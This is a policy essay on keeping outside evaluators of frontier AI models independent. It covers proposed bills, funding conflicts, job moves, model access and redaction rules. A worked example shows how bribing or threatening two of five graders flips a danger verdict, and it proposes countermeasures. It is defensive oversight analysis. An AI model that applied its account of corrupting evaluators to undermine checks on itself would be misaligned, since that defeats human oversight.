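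Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' models. MONITOR would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them.

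| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Outside evaluation | Who evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force for companies that sign | Required, with two exceptions | Evaluators the company appoints |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not required, but the company must disclose its approach | Anyone the company chooses |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Not required | Anyone the company chooses |
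| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors promised by 31 December | An auditor the company hires |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed, in a revised version | Would be part of a federal system | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Would be part of a licensing system | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Would be required before use | Government evaluators |

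The revised FRONTIER Act differs from the July version, H.R. 9925, described in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). H.R. 9925 would have made duties such as independent audits depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the bill would also have overridden new state laws on third-party auditing. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so a state could still pass a stricter auditing rule.

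### Fees, shares and donors

The most common safeguard against financial influence is disclosure. SecureBio's public reports disclose any funding it receives for an assessment, and METR promises to disclose conflicts that it cannot remove. Brundage and his co-authors would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory. Disclosure reveals a financial tie but doesn't remove it. A reader who learns that a company paid for a favourable report can trust it less, but can't tell whether the money affected the findings.

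A limit on income from one client would reduce the pressure itself. The AI Evaluator Forum took a step towards this in September 2026 with an open letter on "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar these evaluators' organisations from having other significant business with frontier AI companies and from taking any payment that depends on their findings, but it sets no limit on the evaluation fee.

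AI evaluators could borrow a fee threshold from financial auditing. Under EU rules, an auditor that earns more than 15% of its total fees from one bank or listed company for three consecutive years must discuss this with the client's audit committee. An evaluator paid equally by five AI developers, with no other income, would get 20% from each. To bring each share down to 15%, it would have to earn a quarter of its income elsewhere. A strict limit could therefore push small evaluators to leave the field or sell other services.

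Shareholding bans, such as those of Anthropic and Apollo Research, remove a more direct incentive. The forum's letter also says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator.

These rules can leave out the people who fund evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticised the forum's twelve members for their ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, charitable foundations and staff who move between organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argued that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator with no shares in AI companies could then depend on a donor who would lose money if the evaluator published a damaging report.

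Bak-Coleman also pointed out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor of the company they test owns them, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Such an evaluator might be too harsh, since a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could delay a rival's launch. His essays identify gaps in the rules and reasons for suspicion, but the ties alone don't show that anyone falsified a finding. METR goes further than AEF-1 by refusing donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

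### Past and future jobs

A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a company and the organisation that examines it. The wait weakens loyalty to a former employer and makes a future job less useful as a reward. Brundage and his co-authors want such periods for moves in both directions.

According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. To illustrate the last gap, he imagines an evaluator who gets a job offer from the company midway through an evaluation, at four times his current salary. Even if the company never mentions the report, the evaluator can see that a harsh one might lose him the offer.

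In financial auditing, US law bars a firm for one year from auditing a public company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit while at that firm. A similar rule for AI could cover only the people who write or approve a verdict, so that junior testers could still change jobs. Restricting job moves for all evaluators would be safer in theory but would make recruitment harder.

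A waiting period also can't stop informal promises of a job after it ends. Requiring evaluators to report job offers they receive during an evaluation would help with offers made openly, and would be much less of a burden than a long ban.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

A company that can choose its evaluator can look for a lenient one, even if every candidate is honest. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of wrongly finding that it has not. If the company secretly hires all three instead of one and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that it publishes a wrong finding rises from 20% to 49%, if the evaluators' errors are independent.

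Brundage and his co-authors propose standard contract terms to guard against such shopping. These terms would work best if companies had to register every evaluation before it began, because outsiders could then ask what had happened to a missing report. The forum proposes another defence in its letter, asking companies to embed several evaluators and let them publish how their conclusions differ.

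A stronger approach would take the choice of evaluator away from the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation, funding and independence. It argues that safety claims now rely entirely on "company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". This is largely true of unreleased models, for which the company's verdict matters most, but slightly overstated in general because METR has also tested models that anyone can download.

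Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pool their payments in a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. An evaluator paid from the fund would not lose its fee for reporting something that one company disliked.

This protection depends on who controls the fund. The AI companies run the Frontier Model Forum, so they would still be paying their examiners as a group unless somebody else decided who got the money. The companies would also have to commit to funding it for several years. If five companies each contributed $4 million a year and could leave at any time, one that was unhappy with a report could remove a fifth of the budget. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but it would need legislation.

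The pool is still a proposal, and no current rule requires one. Brundage and his co-authors call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Access to the model

An independent evaluator without good access to a model may be able to report only that it found nothing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) explains that developers decide who sees their models and in what form. They often give "black-box" access, which lets an evaluator send questions and read the answers but not look inside the model. Researchers cited in the paper found this inadequate for many rigorous audits.

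The EU's code goes further than most rules. Under it, signatories should give some independent evaluators free access to a model even after its release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. This access helps evaluators find abilities that the first tests missed, but only after customers have started using the model.

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies publicly called for embedding outside evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could examine how staff train, test and use a model, rather than seeing only a nearly finished version for a few weeks. But evaluators who share an office with developers may come to sympathise with them, and a company that invited evaluators in can usually ask them to leave.

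Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. A contract covering several models would help, especially if the company could end it only for a stated reason, such as a serious leak, but a legal right of access would help more.

A company could cut off outside researchers who test its model without permission, or threaten to sue them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes calls for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test in good faith. Brundage and his co-authors would limit this protection to auditors who follow established good practice. This condition would discourage reckless testing, but give whoever defined good practice some power over who could investigate.

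### Freedom to publish

Even an evaluator with excellent access may inform no one if the company controls the report. Under the forum's letter, embedded evaluators would have full editorial control, which METR did not have over its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

SecureBio tested the same model. Under its published rules, a developer sees the draft and can identify confidential business information, but has "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's when it can, so that readers don't have to rely on a few favourable lines in a company document.

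Some findings should stay secret, because an account of how a model solved a weapons problem could help someone repeat it. SecureBio withholds such details and says whether leaving them out materially affects its conclusions, but readers have to trust SecureBio to be honest about this. Brundage and his co-authors propose publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. The regulator could then check whether secrecy had been used as an excuse to leave a bad result out of the summary.

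They would also let companies correct factual errors before publication. A log of every requested change would make this safer, because a regulator could see whether the company had asked to fix a wrong date or soften the verdict.

### Who should do the testing?

The main disagreement is over whether private auditors, government staff or the companies themselves should do this work.

Brundage and his co-authors favour private auditors under a public overseer, because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise and staff or move fast enough. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* presents AI assurance as a young field that ranges from technical attacks on a system to reviews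 by doctors and other specialists. A competitive field could supply this range of skills faster than one agency. But competition for customers can also reward leniency, as it did among New York's garages, so it matters a great deal whether the overseer controls who gets hired.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, because there are only roughly five frontier labs, having the government run assessments could be faster than building a private industry from scratch, and more independent. Government testers don't need to win a company's next contract, and a law can give them access that no private evaluator could demand. They may also be able to see classified information about weapons.

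The same analysis warns that an understaffed agency would have to delay releases or approve models it hadn't properly examined. Ministers could also put pressure on the agency, and they would need to influence only one organisation. A more immediate problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and several generations of models could come out in that time.

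Supporters of company testing can point out that developers know their models best and can test them throughout training. Trump said in September that AI companies "have to self-police". OpenAI's finding on Astra shows that a company can reach an inconvenient verdict without an outsider forcing it to. Disclosure laws like California's give companies some reason to follow their own procedures, because a company that publishes its procedure can get into trouble for ignoring it.

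Critics answer that the public can't check a company's verdict when the best evidence is secret. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in telling the Senate that auditing must be "both mandatory and conducted independently". They also want the government, not the companies, to set the safety standards. Otherwise, an independent auditor can only confirm that a company met a standard it chose.

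These approaches can be combined. Companies could keep testing during development, while a public body assigned and paid private evaluators to test models before release. Government specialists could handle the parts that need classified knowledge. This would cost more than any single approach, but an attacker would have to corrupt several institutions that are staffed and funded separately.

Giving evaluators' findings legal force would also give companies more reason to corrupt evaluators. Under most current policies, a company can release a model despite an unfavorable outside report, so it has little reason to bribe or threaten the evaluator. If a regulator could block the release because of that report, the company could lose billions of dollars. A law that gives evaluators this much influence would therefore need to protect them better than today's voluntary rules do.

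## How can graders and their reports be protected against bribes and threats?

Rules on funding don't protect evaluators from threats. Emanuel Fabian had no financial tie to the bettors who threatened him. Paying evaluators from a central fund also would not stop someone from quietly changing a sentence in a finished report. Protection has to come from how graders work and publish.

In a hypothetical case, a public body keeps a pool of twenty specialists in biological weapons, and five of them judge whether a new model would give novices significant help in making such weapons. Each gives the same evidence a whole-number score from 0 to 10, and the panel's score is the median, or middle score. A median of 6 or more means the model has crossed the threshold, and 4 or less means it has not. A median of 5 means "not ruled out", and the stronger safeguards apply until further tests settle the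 question. Someone who wants a "not crossed" result threatens member A and offers member B money.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 7 | Crossed |
| Only A gives in | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | Crossed |
| A and B both shade their scores | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 | Not ruled out |
| A and B both give in fully | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | Not crossed |

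The attacker needs only two of the five members, because E honestly doubts that the model is dangerous.

### Before the test

Before anyone sees the results, the panel should write down what evidence each score requires and how it will treat a borderline median. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's main outcome in advance. OpenAI does part of this by setting indicative scores beforehand.

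In the example, the rule for borderline results makes the attack harder. A and B could easily defend a 5, but that would leave the safeguards in place. To get "not crossed", both must go down to 4 and explain why evidence that fits the written description of a 7 deserves only a 4. The rule can't stop members who are willing to do that. Rigid criteria could also miss a danger that nobody foresaw, so the panel needs to be able to depart from them, provided it publishes its reasons.

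Courts pick jurors at random, and researchers in Gujarat assigned pollution auditors the same way. None of the three leading AI companies' safety frameworks provides for choosing graders at random. If a panel of five were drawn at random from a pool of twenty graders, an attacker who had bribed two of them before the draw would have about a 5% chance of getting both onto the panel. The attacker would have to bribe seven of the twenty to have a better-than-even chance of getting at least two onto it.

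Choosing panel members by random draw gives no protection once an attacker knows who they are, so the draw should happen as late as possible while still leaving members time to prepare. The official who runs the draw could also rig it. Using public lottery numbers to pick from a list fixed beforehand would prevent that.

Before the draw, everyone in the pool should declare their interests, and the organisers should remove anyone with a conflict. AI evaluators already face rules against holding shares in the companies they evaluate, as in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but explicit bans on betting are rarer. The whole pool should be banned from betting and from trading AI companies' shares until the report is out, because members who were not drawn may still hear about the case. These rules would catch a member who had bet on the verdict, but not A, who has nothing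 to declare, or B, if the money arrives in cash.

### While the panel works

Each member should score the evidence alone and write down reasons before the panel meets. Reviewers of medical research grants in the United States already submit preliminary scores this way. Without this step, a corrupt member could skew a colleague's score as well as their own. If B gave a 4 and persuaded D to go from 6 to 4, the verdict would be "not crossed" even if A stayed honest. Discussion can also correct mistakes, so the panel should keep each member's first and final scores, with a reason for any change.

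Sealing the first scores would make later alterations visible. A member types the score and a long random string into a program called a hash function, which turns them into a short code that an outsider keeps. The code doesn't reveal the score, but it will no longer match if anybody changes the score later. Without the random string, anyone could find the score by computing the code for each of the eleven possible scores. UMA's token holders seal their votes on Polymarket disputes, but the leading AI companies' frameworks contain no such procedure for graders.

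Sealing scores helps only against pressure that comes afterwards. Suppose B took the money a week before the panel sealed its scores, and the threat reaches A the day after. A's honest 7 is on record, so if A argues for a 4, colleagues can see the change and ask about it. B's sealed score was already a 4, so they see no change to question. If A's 7 stands, the median is 6 and the verdict is still "crossed".

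A contact log would record every approach to a member about the case, including friendly ones like the first email to Fabian. It would reveal the offer to B if B refused and reported it, or if the attacker had tried an honest member first, but not if B took the money and said nothing.

An edit log shows who changed which sentence and when. It could have identified whoever altered the Institute for the Study of War's map, but only after Polymarket had paid out. To stop such a change before the payout, a second person would have to approve each edit. Evaluators already keep some records, but these cover tests rather than approaches from strangers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes guidance from ten governments' institutes on appropriate logs for evaluations.

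Intruders can also steal or alter logs. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of its credits for running public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. An evaluator should therefore keep a copy of its log where its own staff cannot change it.

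A second team could re-grade a random sample, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. AISI already runs a related check by comparing its AI graders with human experts. Suppose each panel member also marks 100 of the model's answers as useful or useless to a novice, and B marks 15 useful ones as useless to support a low score. A sample of 20 would contain about three of them. Honest specialists might disagree about another two, so the second team would find about five disagreements, mostly with B giving the lower mark. That would justify re-marking all the answers, but it wouldn't prove bribery. Re-grading also wouldn't detect the lie if B marked the answers honestly and lied only in the overall score.

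### After the verdict

Statistical agencies announce publication dates months ahead, which makes it hard to hold back an unfavorable figure unnoticed. A panel of graders could do the same and publish on the announced date, even if it had to call the evidence inconclusive. A grader pressured to delay the report could then truthfully say that nobody on the panel can do so. A fixed date would not prevent the panel from publishing a false report on time.

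Anthropic has a weaker version of this rule. When it commissions a full external review, it asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November.

Published dissent would help if A and B both gave in. C and D could explain why they scored the evidence at 8 and 6, and readers would know where to look for a mistake. Judges on many courts publish dissents, and outside reviewers already disagree publicly with the AI companies they review. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by then.

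A dissent is more useful if it includes evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She also thinks it may be too early to talk of "verifying" safety, because companies don't yet make standardised claims that an outsider could prove false. If a panel published only its scores, readers would also have to rely on opaque judgement, with five opinions and no way to choose between them.

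Evaluators should also say whether a company removed anything from their report. METR now does this routinely, and the terms it works under have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes in wording and clarity and some improvements to the method. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to say whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

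Evaluators can also disclose redactions in a single report that covers several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted information important to the report's conclusions.

Companies' own documents need similar statements. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in its public risk reports, and asks external reviewers whether they agree with its stated reasons. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of the February report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the safety documents they must publish, and to keep the redacted text for five years so that an investigator could check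 it later. However, redaction statements don't cover anything an author was too afraid to include in the first draft.

Finally, the panel needs a way to correct real mistakes without giving in to attackers who pretend to have found one. The bettors who wanted Fabian to change his story asked for a correction. Anyone who thinks the panel has made a mistake should write to an outside editor, who publishes the request, the decision and both versions of the text. That way, nobody could press A into quietly "fixing" a detail. METR came close to this process when it published its original and updated reviews of the February report and explained the differences.

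### Should the graders be anonymous?

The main argument for hiding graders' names is that an attacker can't threaten someone they can't identify. Fabian's byline let bettors look up his neighbourhood and family. In the 1990s, Colombia and Peru used "faceless judges", whose identities were secret, to try terrorism cases and, in Colombia, drug trafficking cases.

The opposing argument is that named experts have more to lose. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* says the firm uses no anonymous raters because public standing makes "quiet capture, pressure, or expedient compromise materially harder". Forum AI sells the judgement of prominent experts and offers no data to support this claim, and its work covers politics and breaking news rather than weapons. Still, the argument is sensible for bribery, since B would risk a career as well as a fine. It is weaker for threats,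 because a good reputation doesn't protect A's family.

Publishing graders' names also lets outsiders check for conflicts of interest. In 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Peru's use of faceless judges, partly because defendants had no way to assess the competence of judges they couldn't identify. The Cato Institute argues that because the US government evaluates AI models in secret, people can suspect that officials approved a model out of cronyism or blocked one for political reasons.

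The panel could hide its members' names until it publishes its report. An attacker would then have trouble finding members to bribe or threaten in time, and the public could still examine the members' records afterwards. This works less well in a small field. If the panel's five members come from a pool of twenty people, an attacker could threaten all twenty. The attacker could also threaten to retaliate once the names are published.

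Publishing the graders' names but not who gave which score would partly protect them from bribes and threats. An attacker couldn't tell whether a threatened grader had obeyed or a bribed one had earned the money. Secret ballots protect voters from bribery in the same way. But two other safeguards, signed dissents and sealed scores, could undermine this secrecy. A signed dissent reveals its author's position, so dissents would have to be unsigned. A grader who kept the random string from a sealed score could use it to prove the score to a briber, so the organisers would need to generate the string and keep it from the graders.

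This secrecy would also fail if the members all gave similar scores, because everyone would know roughly how each had voted. And it would protect a corrupt member from public criticism. An independent inspector could keep a sealed record of who gave which score and open it if evidence of bribery emerged. For a biological threshold, where a false verdict could be worth a great deal and the experts are few, publishing the members' names after a delay, without linking them to scores, seems a better compromise than permanent anonymity or full disclosure. METR's October review names three contributors, while its November review credits only METR.

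### Help for the person under pressure

SB 53 protects some evaluators from their employers. The law's text, in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who saw managers falsify a verdict could probably report it.

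Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. This helps an evaluator whose employer claims to have dismissed them for poor work. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights but, as the title suggests, finds the protections inadequate.

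The law's special protections don't cover disclosures to journalists. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments also removed contractors from the protections, so A and B wouldn't be covered if they were outside specialists on contract to a developer. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

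A federal bill could fill part of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), the bill would let workers take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. BillTrack50 (2025) summarises the bill as covering independent contractors too. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January.

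The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects self-employed people and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and in some circumstances it covers disclosures to the public. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of violations of the Act. An evaluator who reported only that a company had ignored its own voluntary policy might not be protected.

Anthropic has a policy against retaliation. It says an update published on 24 March 2026 expanded the channels for reporting breaches of its safety framework and let staff make informal inquiries first. That option could help an evaluator who feels pressed to soften a finding but isn't sure anyone has broken a rule. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, examined an earlier version and found that it was written for employees and directors, but that evaluation organisations also seemed able to use the channel. Anthropic could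 remove the doubt by naming outside evaluators in the policy.

The legal safe harbours proposed for good-faith testers would protect them against another threat, lawsuits. At a 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI, the researcher Deb Raji listed a lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers AI auditors face. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections cover software security testing but need to explicitly cover testing for other risks, such as harmful outputs. Existing protections might therefore not cover a test of whether a model gives weapons advice. But a safe harbour could also protect people who extract dangerous instructions and claim to be doing research, unless it requires testers to follow established practice, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

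None of these laws would stop a stranger who threatened A over a bet. A would need help from the police and from the panel's organisers, who should have arranged a police contact, a lawyer and temporary accommodation before the work began. Fabian credits both publicity and the police with ending the threats against him, so organisers could promise to publish every threat once the police agree. A would then not have to decide alone whether to make a threat public.

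A grader who has been threatened would probably have to step down, but automatic replacement creates a new weakness. An attacker who expected a grader to score the evidence highly could threaten them just to get a more lenient substitute. If the threatened grader had already sealed a score, it should count. Otherwise the organisers should draw a substitute at random from the rest of the pool, so that the attacker can't choose who it is.

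### What the precautions cost

Sealing scores and keeping logs take hours, but re-grading could take a week or more. In the earlier example of a model that raises a company's revenue by 10%, a week's delay cost about $130 million. Delay can also be dangerous if staff are already using the model inside the company. The stronger safeguards should therefore apply while the panel works. The attacker would then also have less to gain from delaying a finding of "crossed".

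Every extra grader could leak details of how a model solved a weapons problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests making some results public, sharing others only with trusted experts and keeping the rest private. Information would reach a wider audience only if there was high confidence that sharing it was safe. Canada's AI safety institute also supports withholding sensitive details, but argues for as much openness as possible.

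Such limits weaken the other safeguards. For example, C may have scored the evidence at 8 because of one answer that is too dangerous to publish. The public report could then state only that C's dissent rested on restricted evidence, while a regulator received the full text. This keeps the dangerous answer from the public, but readers of the public report can't judge how strong the dissent is.

The precautions could also drive experts away. People who have to give up shares, record their conversations and accept some risk of threats may prefer other work, especially the most able, as Dal Bó's model predicts. A smaller pool is easier to corrupt. If half of the twenty specialists left but A and B stayed, the chance of drawing both would rise from 5% to 22%. Paying everyone in the pool a regular fee, whether or not they served, would help keep it large.
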